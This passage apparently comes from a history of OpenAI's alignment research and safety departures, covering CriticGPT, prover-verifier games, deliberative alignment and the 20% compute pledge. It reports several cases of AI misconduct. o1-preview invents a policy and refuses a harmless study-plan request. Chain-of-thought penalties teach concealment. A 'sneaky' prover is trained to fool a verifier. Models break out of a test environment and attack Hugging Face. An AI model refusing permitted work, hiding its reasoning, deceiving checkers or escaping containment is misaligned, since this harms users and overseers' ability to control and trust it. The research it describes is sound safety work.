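The critic was also useful outside programming. The researchers ran it on ChatGPT training answers that a first labeller had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a second labeller who read the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Without critiques, second labellers gave substantially lower ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. Part of the gap comes from the critic picking out weaker answers, and part may come from labellers being too easily persuaded.

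McAleese and colleagues did not test whether training a chatbot on critic-assisted labels improves its code, which they said would have been too expensive. They warned that a critic could replace people's scattered mistakes with its own consistent biases, which might do more harm in RLHF. The programs in their tests were also short and fitted in a single file, which makes them much easier to review than the research code Claude now writes at Anthropic.

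### Prover-verifier games

CriticGPT helps people check an answer after a model has written it. Another approach is to train the model to write answers that are easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first showed why this might be necessary. They trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school maths problems and rewarded it only for correct final answers. Its accuracy rose, but it began solving each problem in several ways at once, and its solutions eventually became almost unreadable. Contractors who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate as training went on.

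The researchers' remedy was a game between a strong model, the prover, and a much weaker one, the verifier. They wanted the game to achieve completeness, meaning that the prover gives correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and soundness, meaning that no prover of the same kind can get a wrong solution past the verifier.

Each round began by training the verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using a mixture from earlier rounds. The prover then learned by reinforcement learning to play two roles. In the helpful role it tried to write correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role it tried to write convincing wrong ones. The next verifier trained on the new deceptions. The reward compared the verifier's score for a solution with the average for that problem and role, as in this table with invented scores:

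| Role | Solution | Score relative to average | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | Correct | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| Helpful | Wrong | +0.8 | −0.8 |
| Sneaky | Wrong | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| Sneaky | Correct | +0.8 | −0.8 |
| Either | Either | Below 0 | −1 |

In the bottom row, being convincing is the first priority in both roles. When the researchers put correctness first instead, training went worse. They suspected the two roles had drifted into different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without checking the mathematics.

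Over several rounds, the helpful solutions became more accurate and people judged their correctness more reliably. The sneaky solutions went from obvious nonsense to small errors, such as translating one phrase of a problem into the wrong equation, and people caught fewer of them. This surprised the researchers, who had trained the prover only against a small model, with no human judges. The evidence about sneaky solutions comes from a pilot study that the researchers thought had design flaws.

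By the end of training, the helpful prover's solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's and substantially more accurate. They were still less accurate than those of the model rewarded only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues called this loss of accuracy a legibility tax, a kind of alignment tax. Their estimate of it may be too high, because the prover had to reason and present its case in the same text. They suggested letting one model reason freely and training a second to turn the result into a readable proof. This would also avoid putting pressure on the chain of thought, which they feared could teach a model to hide its intentions. OpenAI's 2025 experiments with penalties on the chain of thought produced that kind of concealment.

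The method worked when the verifier had between about 1/1,000 and 1/60 of the prover's pretraining compute. At 1/10,000, training became unstable. With equal compute, the verifier did not become harder to fool, perhaps because a sneaky prover can easily predict the mistakes of a model like itself. The weak-to-strong experiments had raised a similar worry, that a student model could predict its supervisor's errors.

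The researchers needed to know the correct answers to train either model. They tested the method on one set of easy problems and left the harder case, where nobody knows the correct answers, for later work.

### Was GPT-5 trained with a descendant of the verifier?

In 2025 some people saw a connection between this research and GPT-5. Palazzolo and Woo's *Inside OpenAI's Rocky Path to GPT-5*, in The Information, describes OpenAI's troubles with the model and researchers' belief that advances in reinforcement learning would help. The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares to launch GPT-5, but big leaps are unlikely* relays The Information's reporting and mentions a "universal verifier" that automatically rates a model's answers, even for subjective tasks such as creative writing. OpenAI had reportedly used it for the model that reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

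This is reasonable evidence that OpenAI was using an automatic verifier in reinforcement learning while it prepared GPT-5, but it does not establish that the verifier came from the 2024 paper. The Decoder's article does not mention prover-verifier games. It reports that OpenAI was relying more and more on the universal verifier, but does not explain what part the verifier played in training GPT-5 itself.

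The name "universal verifier" is also weak evidence of a link to the 2024 method. OpenAI had called its models for grading maths solutions "verifiers" since 2021, and it had used GPT-4 to grade answers against written rules since 2023. The distinctive parts of the 2024 method were a deliberately weaker verifier, a prover trained to deceive it, and the aim of making solutions readable. The Decoder reports none of these. Readers who pieced together other accounts thought the universal verifier looked up sources and might use more computation than the model it graded, which would be almost the opposite of the 2024 design. A verifier for creative writing would also have had to work without an answer key, a problem Kirchner and colleagues had left unsolved.

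The prover-verifier work may be linked to the universal verifier, since OpenAI would have had the paper's code and some of its staff. But on the public evidence, it is one of several possible sources, and the claim that it led to GPT-5 is a guess.

### Deliberative alignment

On 20 December 2024, OpenAI published deliberative alignment, a method that teaches a reasoning model the text of the company's safety policies and trains it to think about them before it answers. In ordinary RLHF, the model never sees the policies, so it has to work out the rules from labelled examples. It also has to answer at once. OpenAI blamed these two limitations for many harmful answers and needless refusals.

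The training has four steps, none of which requires people to write or label answers by hand. First, a reasoning model trained only to be helpful receives a prompt and the relevant policy, then writes a chain of thought that refers to the policy, followed by an answer. Second, a reward model with access to the policy filters out poor examples. Third, OpenAI deletes the policy from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the remaining examples, so that it learns to recall the rules without being shown them. Fourth, OpenAI uses reinforcement learning, with the same reward model scoring the answers.

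In an example OpenAI gave, a user asked o1 for an untraceable way to take payments for a pornographic website. The user encoded the request in a simple cipher and told o1 not to print the decoded text. In its chain of thought, o1 decoded the message, noticed that the user was trying to trick it, went through the policy on helping people evade the police, and refused.

*Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, sums up deliberative alignment as Constitutional AI with a chain of thought. Constitutional AI is Anthropic's method of having a model judge answers by written principles. According to OpenAI, Constitutional AI uses the principles only to produce training labels, whereas deliberative alignment teaches them to the model directly.

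OpenAI used the method for its o-series of reasoning models. The o1 system card compares o1 with GPT-4o, using an automatic grader to judge their answers. The table shows these scores as error rates.

| Error | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers to difficult harmful requests | 28.7% | 8% |
| Unsafe answers in toxic conversations from real users | 5.5% | 2% |
| Refusals of harmless requests, standard test | 9% | 7% |
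| Refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous | 7.6% | 6% |
| Unsafe answers to requests with images | 1% | 4% |
| Refusals of harmless requests with images | 52% | 4% |

OpenAI described o1 as better on both kinds of error, which is true of the text tests. The largest improvement there was in wrongful compliance. Wrongful refusals fell only slightly, but any fall is a good result because safety training often increases them. On the image tests, o1 refused far fewer harmless requests but gave slightly more unsafe answers, a trade-off most developers would probably accept.

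These figures do not isolate the effect of deliberative alignment, because o1 is also a more capable model than GPT-4o. An earlier version, o1-preview, gave unsafe answers to 6.6% of the difficult requests, slightly fewer than the final o1, and refused only 2.4% of the harmless requests that sounded dangerous.

Reasoning about rules can also introduce a new kind of error, because a model that works from its memory of the rules can misremember them. OpenAI had GPT-4o look for deception in about 100,000 of o1-preview's answers to artificial prompts, and it flagged 0.17% of them. In about half of the flagged answers, o1-preview had invented a policy and then withheld information to comply with it. One user, apparently applying to a university in China, asked for help with a study plan. o1-preview reasoned that this would be academic cheating, called it "doping" and refused. OpenAI did not say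 whether deliberative alignment had caused such mistakes.

Critics of deliberative alignment mostly accept that it works for the problem it addresses. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Deliberative Alignment*, called it good work and found the results against jailbreaks better than he would have expected. He noted that people had designed those jailbreaks for models that do not reason, so new ones aimed at the chain of thought might work better.

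Mowshowitz objected mainly to relying on deliberative alignment for more capable models. The method helps a model apply the rules more accurately if its goal is already to follow them. If the model has other goals, more careful reasoning about the rules could make it better at pursuing those goals without technically breaking any rules. The training would discourage deception only where the written policy forbids it. AI also judges AI throughout the training, so an early mistake could grow from one stage to the next. People check the final results, but Mowshowitz thought they would catch roughly the same problems that existing methods caught.

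Outside researchers could not directly repeat the work because OpenAI had not released the policies or the training data. *STAR-1* (2025) supplied an open version, using policies for eight kinds of harm based on the published usage rules of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, and chains of thought generated by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Fine-tuning other reasoning models on 1,000 examples improved their safety scores by 40% on average and lowered their reasoning scores by about 1%, so the basic method does not depend on OpenAI's resources. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) examines weaker models that learn this kind of reasoning from stronger ones, and traces remaining unsafe behaviour to the weaker models' base models.

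Several of OpenAI's product safety researchers worked on more than one of these methods. Eric Wallace, Johannes Heidecke and Alex Beutel worked on both the instruction hierarchy and deliberative alignment, and Alec Helyar worked on rule-based rewards before joining the deliberative alignment project. In August 2025, OpenAI introduced another method with GPT-5, called safe-completions, which trains a model to give whatever help it safely can instead of choosing between full compliance and refusal.

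## The resignations of 2024 and how far the work depended on those who left

Ilya Sutskever voted to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023, and the board chose him to give Altman the news. OpenAI's staff rebelled, Altman returned within days, and Sutskever lost his board seat after saying he deeply regretted his part. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that Sutskever never went back to work at the company, though he did not formally leave until May 2024.

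Some reports said Sutskever co-led the Superalignment team remotely during those months. Kahn's sources denied this and said he had no access to the team's work. If they are right, Jan Leike was already running the team alone in December 2023, when it published its weak-to-strong paper with both men's names on it.

### Departures from February 2024 to January 2025

William Saunders, who had co-led the project in which GPT-4 explained GPT-2's neurons, left in February 2024. In April The Information reported that OpenAI had dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, who had co-written the weak-to-strong paper, for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner later said the supposed leak was a brainstorming document about safety and security, which he had shared with outside researchers for comment. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance, resigned in April because he no longer trusted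 OpenAI's leaders to handle AGI responsibly.

Sutskever and Leike resigned within days of each other in mid-May. Sutskever wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was safe and beneficial, but Leike wrote that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about core priorities "for quite some time, until we reached a breaking point" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). OpenAI then told the roughly 25 people still on the team that it was disbanding the group and moving them elsewhere in the company.

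OpenAI's exit agreements allowed it to take back a former employee's vested equity for criticising the company. Those who left therefore had a financial reason to say little, so a friendly or silent departure in early 2024 is weak evidence that the person was satisfied. After Vox reported on the clause, Altman said that he had not known about it, that OpenAI had never enforced it and that the company was changing its paperwork.

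Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike in a joint post and called for a tight feedback loop and rigorous testing. They wrote that it was hard to make a new technology safe for the first time, according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). Kahn read the post as a change of emphasis, away from working out in advance how to make much more powerful models safe, which had been the Superalignment team's purpose, and towards testing the models OpenAI was developing.

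More researchers left over the summer. Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, lists Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Collin Burns, Jeff Wu, Jonathan Uesato, Steven Bills, Yura Burda, Todor Markov and John Schulman, who went to Anthropic in August. In October, Miles Brundage resigned after more than six years, and OpenAI disbanded the AGI Readiness team he advised, according to Obsolete's *End of an Era*. The team had studied how prepared OpenAI and the rest of the world were for AGI, and Brundage thought neither was ready. Lilian Weng, the head of safety systems, left in November. Nolan (2025), in *Another OpenAI researcher quits*, reported that Steven Adler, another safety researcher, announced his exit in January 2025 and called the race towards AGI a "very risky gamble".

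Kokotajlo estimated in August 2024 that about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on AGI safety and that about 16 remained. He did not think the departures were coordinated: "I think it's just people sort of individually giving up." An OpenAI spokesperson gave no headcount in response, but said the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems" and believed in its scientific approach to risk.

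The estimate comes from one former employee, Kokotajlo, and depends on whom he counted as working on AGI safety. It leaves out the much larger number of people who worked on the safety of existing products. Goldman's article also does not compare it with turnover in the rest of the company, which was losing senior people too, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, who left that autumn. But Goldman's list of names does not depend on the estimate, and several people on it had led or co-written OpenAI's best-known alignment research.

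### What OpenAI promised in computing power

Leike had complained that his team was sometimes "struggling for compute". OpenAI had promised the team 20% of its computing power, but had described the promise in more than one way.

| When | Share | Share of what | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023, first paragraph of the announcement | 20% | What OpenAI had "secured to date" | "This effort", meaning the new team's |
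| July 2023, later in the same announcement | 20%, "over the next four years" | What OpenAI had "secured to date" | Aligning superintelligence, with many teams contributing |
| August 2024, post by Altman | At least 20% | "The computing resources" | Safety efforts across the whole company |

Altman's post, quoted by NDTV, wrongly presented this as what the company had said the previous July. In its announcement, OpenAI did expect other teams to help, which gives him some support, but the goal was still to align superintelligence. OpenAI treated the safety of current models such as ChatGPT as separate, existing work. Under Altman's wording, the computing power OpenAI used to train ChatGPT to refuse harmful requests could count towards the 20%.

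A group of US senators had written to OpenAI that summer to ask whether it would honour the pledge and, if not, what percentage it was devoting to safety research. Senator Schatz's office published the letter. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered that the commitment had always covered safety work across the company and that OpenAI was keeping it, but he did not say how much it had devoted to that work.

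The timing was also unclear. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team how OpenAI would calculate the 20%, and gave several possible interpretations. The table applies them to a hypothetical case in which the chips OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could do 100 units of work a year.

| Reading | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
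| 5% a year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Most of it at the end | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 20 |

Under the most generous reading, the team would have received four times as much as under the others. Under the last reading, the team would have been exactly on schedule if it had received 1% in its first year.

### What the team received

Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never got close to 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Its share came through the ordinary budget, which OpenAI reviewed every quarter. Researchers could ask for more between reviews, but senior managers routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and Murati and others took part in the decisions. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

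In April 2026 The New Yorker reported that four people who had worked on or closely with the team said it had only 1% to 2% of OpenAI's computing power, according to excerpts in Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary. One researcher said most of this was "on the oldest cluster with the worst chips". The researchers believed OpenAI was keeping its better hardware for work that made money, which the company disputes.

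The 1% to 2% is a share of all the computing power OpenAI had at the time, whereas the pledge was a share of what it had secured by July 2023. The company was adding chips, so the team's portion was probably somewhat larger as a share of the older total. But this cannot close the gap, because OpenAI would have needed ten times its July 2023 computing power for 2% of the new total to equal 20% of the old one.

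OpenAI can still argue that it had not broken the literal promise by May 2024, because more than three of the four years remained. But The New Yorker's reporting suggests that it had no plan to provide most of the computing power later. When Leike complained to Murati, she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. By then the pledge had already helped OpenAI keep staff, according to Leike, who called it "a pretty effective retention tool".

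The sources disagree about when the shortage began. Five people told Kahn that it got worse after the boardroom crisis of November 2023, while another said that the team had been short of computing power from the beginning, in July 2023. Both accounts could be true, but they imply different causes. If the shortage mostly followed the crisis, the team suffered because Sutskever, its most powerful member, had fallen out with Altman. If it was there from the start, OpenAI was failing to honour the pledge while Sutskever was still chief scientist and on good terms with Altman.

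It is harder to establish what research the shortage prevented. Kahn's source said it blocked the team's "more ambitious ideas" but did not name any. The team did have enough compute to fine-tune GPT-4 for the weak-to-strong paper.

McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT, the bug-finding model, with less computing power than was used for ChatGPT, and gave this as one reason a version of it sometimes caught fewer problems than ChatGPT did. They used as much of ChatGPT's comparison data as their computing budget allowed. Cost also kept them from testing whether the critic's help leads to a better chatbot, though some of that cost would have been labellers' pay. These limits are consistent with a shortage of computing power, but every research team works within a budget, so they do not show how severe the shortage was.

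Saunders (2024), in *Written Testimony of William Saunders*, told a US Senate subcommittee that the team's leaders and many key researchers had resigned "after struggling to get the resources they needed to be successful". He had left before the worst of it, and he was arguing for regulation, so he was not a neutral witness. But his account agrees with Leike's and with those of Kahn's anonymous sources. It also means that the team's difficulties partly caused the resignations, so the resignations were not simply the event that ended its work.

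### Who wrote the papers and who left

How much OpenAI lost depends on what the people who left had been working on. The table covers four of OpenAI's best-known research projects. Less prominent people often leave without an announcement, so the numbers in the last column are minimums.

| Work | Lead authors | Senior figures among the authors | Authors gone by the end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
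| InstructGPT (2022) | Nine, including Long Ouyang, Wu, Ryan Lowe, Paul Christiano and Leike | Leike and Lowe as team leads, Christiano, Schulman | At least 6 of 20: Christiano, Amanda Askell, Jacob Hilton, Wu, Leike, Schulman |
| Process supervision (2023) | Hunter Lightman, Vineet Kosaraju, Burda, Karl Cobbe | Leike, Schulman, Sutskever | At least 4 of 10: Burda, Leike, Schulman, Sutskever |
| Weak-to-strong generalization (2023) | Ten, including Burns, Izmailov, Kirchner, Aschenbrenner, Wu, Bowen Baker and Leo Gao | Leike, Sutskever | At least 7 of 12: Burns, Izmailov, Kirchner, Aschenbrenner, Wu, Leike, Sutskever |
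| CriticGPT (2024) | Nat McAleese, Michael Pokorny, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, Evgenia Nitishinskaya, Maja Trębacz | Leike | At least 1 of 6: Leike |

Leike, who co-wrote all four papers, had left OpenAI, as had Sutskever and Schulman, who each co-wrote two. OpenAI lost nearly all of the senior people who had sponsored this research, but the loss of lead authors varied widely between papers. Half of the weak-to-strong paper's lead authors left within a year of publishing it, including Burns, who had the idea for it. Only one of the process supervision paper's four lead authors is known to have left. CriticGPT's five lead authors were all still at OpenAI when they published the paper in June 2024.

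Counting the authors who had left by 2024 can overstate or understate how far the work depended on them. Christiano and Askell had left OpenAI before the InstructGPT paper appeared, so their absence in 2024 was not new. InstructGPT's authors had mattered most in 2021, when a small team was the only group at OpenAI that knew how to train a general assistant with human feedback. By 2023 more than a hundred people did related work, and they could continue without any one of the original team. Weak-to-strong generalization, however, was only five months old when its team dissolved, and no product group had a reason to take it over.

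Researchers who left could also continue the work elsewhere. Leike and Kirchner both co-wrote the 2026 Anthropic paper in which copies of Claude worked on the weak-to-strong problem. The departures therefore harmed the field less than it may appear from inside OpenAI. But they also support OpenAI's critics, because the best-known later result on the weak-to-strong idea came from a competitor that had hired the staff OpenAI lost.

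### Ideas and the power to fund them

McAleese and colleagues thanked Leike and Sutskever "for their vision of superalignment" a month after both had resigned. They also thanked Burns, Wu and Schulman, among others, for detailed comments on the draft, and those three had left by the end of August. Much of the work also depended on people outside the alignment teams. In the paper's acknowledgements, McAleese and colleagues credited those who maintained the training software, the platform team that ran the chips, and the staff who managed human data.

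A research leader's decisions affect publications only after a delay. McAleese and colleagues collected data for several months before they wrote up CriticGPT, and they described the method as the first step of recursive reward modelling, which Leike had proposed in 2018. His team could finish that step after he left because he had already helped choose it. They did not know when a second step would be worth taking, or whether critiques would suit recursive reward modelling at all, and a leader's judgment would matter more for those questions. The papers of June and July 2024 are therefore good evidence of what the Superalignment team could do, but weak evidence that OpenAI could continue the programme without its leaders.

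A leader's published ideas are easier to replace than the leader's influence. Leike had explained his plan in blog posts and hours of interviews, and anyone at OpenAI could have followed it. But Kahn's sources said Sutskever was the only person on the team with enough political capital to argue successfully for its computing power. He was a co-founder, the chief scientist and a director. Leike had run alignment for three years and understood the research better than almost anyone, but he could not get the team's requests for computing power approved.

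Sutskever may have failed to secure the computing power even at the height of his influence, since one source dated the shortage to the team's first months. If that source is right, losing his support mattered less to the team than the fact that OpenAI's leaders had never agreed to provide the computing power they had announced.

The other projects needed much less protection of this kind. Paying customers liked InstructGPT, and process supervision came from a team whose main aim was to make models better at reasoning. Even CriticGPT, a Superalignment project, used ChatGPT's training data, labellers and starting model, which OpenAI was paying for anyway. Research on supervising models that did not yet exist had no such support. It depended more than any of the others on someone powerful who was willing to fund it, so it was the most at risk in November 2023.

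### Work that continued without them

Several authors in the table stayed and kept publishing. Baker, who worked on both process supervision and weak-to-strong generalization, led OpenAI's 2025 study of monitoring a model's written reasoning, in which a weaker model helped supervise a stronger one. Manas Joglekar, who also worked on weak-to-strong generalization, was the second author of OpenAI's deliberative alignment paper in December 2024. Lightman, Kosaraju and Cobbe went on to work on the reasoning models.

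Kokotajlo himself told Goldman that some of the team's remaining members had moved to groups where they could work on similar projects, which is some evidence that the work continued. He also described a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research about the risks of AGI, and said that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff were gaining influence over what was appropriate to release. If he is right, a shorter list of publications could partly reflect tighter control rather than less research. OpenAI's only response to Goldman's request for comment was a statement that its spokesperson gave later.

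Alignment research at OpenAI continued after the resignations. In 2026 the company has a public *Alignment Research Blog*, where its researchers post informal updates. One post introduces LASER, which combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to pick out the conversations most worth checking for safety problems. In another, Jakub Pachocki, who succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist, calls for stronger safeguards and international coordination. Pachocki has the kind of seniority that Kahn's sources thought the team had lost when Sutskever left.

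A large part of OpenAI's safety work had never belonged to Leike or Sutskever, so the the break in 2024 was much less sharp than their fame suggested. Johannes Heidecke, who joined the company in 2021 as a safety analyst, worked on rule-based rewards, the instruction hierarchy and deliberative alignment, and took over from Weng as head of safety systems in 2024. OpenAI published the first two methods while the Superalignment team was breaking up and the third at the end of the year. It used all three in its products.

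But the work that continued was mainly on current models and their immediate successors. The 2023 plan was for a dedicated team, with its own large supply of computing power, to spend four years on a problem whose solution might never improve a product. Nobody at OpenAI took over that arrangement. The job of the company's small Mission Alignment team was to promote OpenAI's mission, though some sources, including The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, call the team Superalignment's successor.

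### The departures of 2026

The people who had provided this continuity then began to leave too. Sandhini Agarwal, who co-wrote the InstructGPT paper, co-led GPT-4's system card and later led safety teams, left in July 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). Heidecke left at about the same time. Joshua Achiam, the former head of Mission Alignment, also left, as did Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, who had been at the company for less than a year.

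Safety was only one of the areas affected. The same summer, OpenAI lost its chief revenue officer, its former chief operating officer and Altman's deputy. A source told Axios that people saw the executive departures as an overdue removal of underperforming leaders before the company went public. That may explain some of the exits, but it explains a sales executive's departure better than that of Agarwal, who had been publishing safety research at OpenAI since the InstructGPT project.

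OpenAI had by now closed or reorganised a series of safety teams:

| Team | When | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | May 2024 | Moved about 25 people to other teams after both leaders resigned |
| AGI Readiness | October 2024 | Disbanded it as Brundage left |
| Mission Alignment | February 2026 | Moved its staff and made Achiam "chief futurist" |
| Safety systems | July 2026 | Put it under Mia Glaese, vice president of research and safety |
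| Preparedness | July 2026 | Divided its work by subject among senior staff |

The last row is in dispute. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness, the team that assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied it, telling The Next Web that it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for self-improving AI, all reporting to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) points out that both sides describe nearly the same arrangement and disagree about whether to call it a team. Dylan Scandinaro, who had led Preparedness for about five months, stayed at OpenAI to work on self-improving AI.

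Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff that the July reorganisation would give safety work "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. This aim is reasonable, because researchers who work beside the people training a model can raise a problem before it becomes hard to fix, and their warnings are more likely to be read. Critics replied that a safety group inside the research organisation has less power to delay a launch. The Superalignment team's history lends this objection some support, since research managers had decided how much computing power the team received.

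There is also evidence from that summer that OpenAI's procedures could work after so many changes of staff. In early August the company slowed development of its next model because the model's cyber abilities had reached the "critical" level in OpenAI's own framework. The decision was costly, and neither Leike nor Heidecke was there to press for it. But it followed a serious failure in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Nobody noticed for months.

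At the start of October, OpenAI parted ways with three more researchers, who it said had broken its rules on handling sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. Aschenbrenner and Izmailov faced a similar accusation in 2024.

David Robinson, who had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned publicly the same week and explained his decision in an essay in The Atlantic. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) quotes his view that AI companies are not being "nearly careful enough". He thought OpenAI moved too quickly from one launch to the next to take enough care, and he wanted the leading laboratories to work as rigorously as nuclear power plants. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

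Robinson criticised the company's whole approach of releasing models, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards. He wrote that this "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures were growing with the models' abilities, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). He gave the Hugging Face attack as an example. Leike had instead complained that OpenAI neglected research on future systems. Robinson worked on the part of the safety programme that had kept its funding, had a fixed place in every major launch and had survived the exits of 2024.

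He had been at OpenAI for three and a half years, so he arrived around the time of GPT-4's release. He wrote that this made him "among the longest-tenured employees at the company". Few of his colleagues by then could have been there when OpenAI held back the finished GPT-4 for six months to test it.
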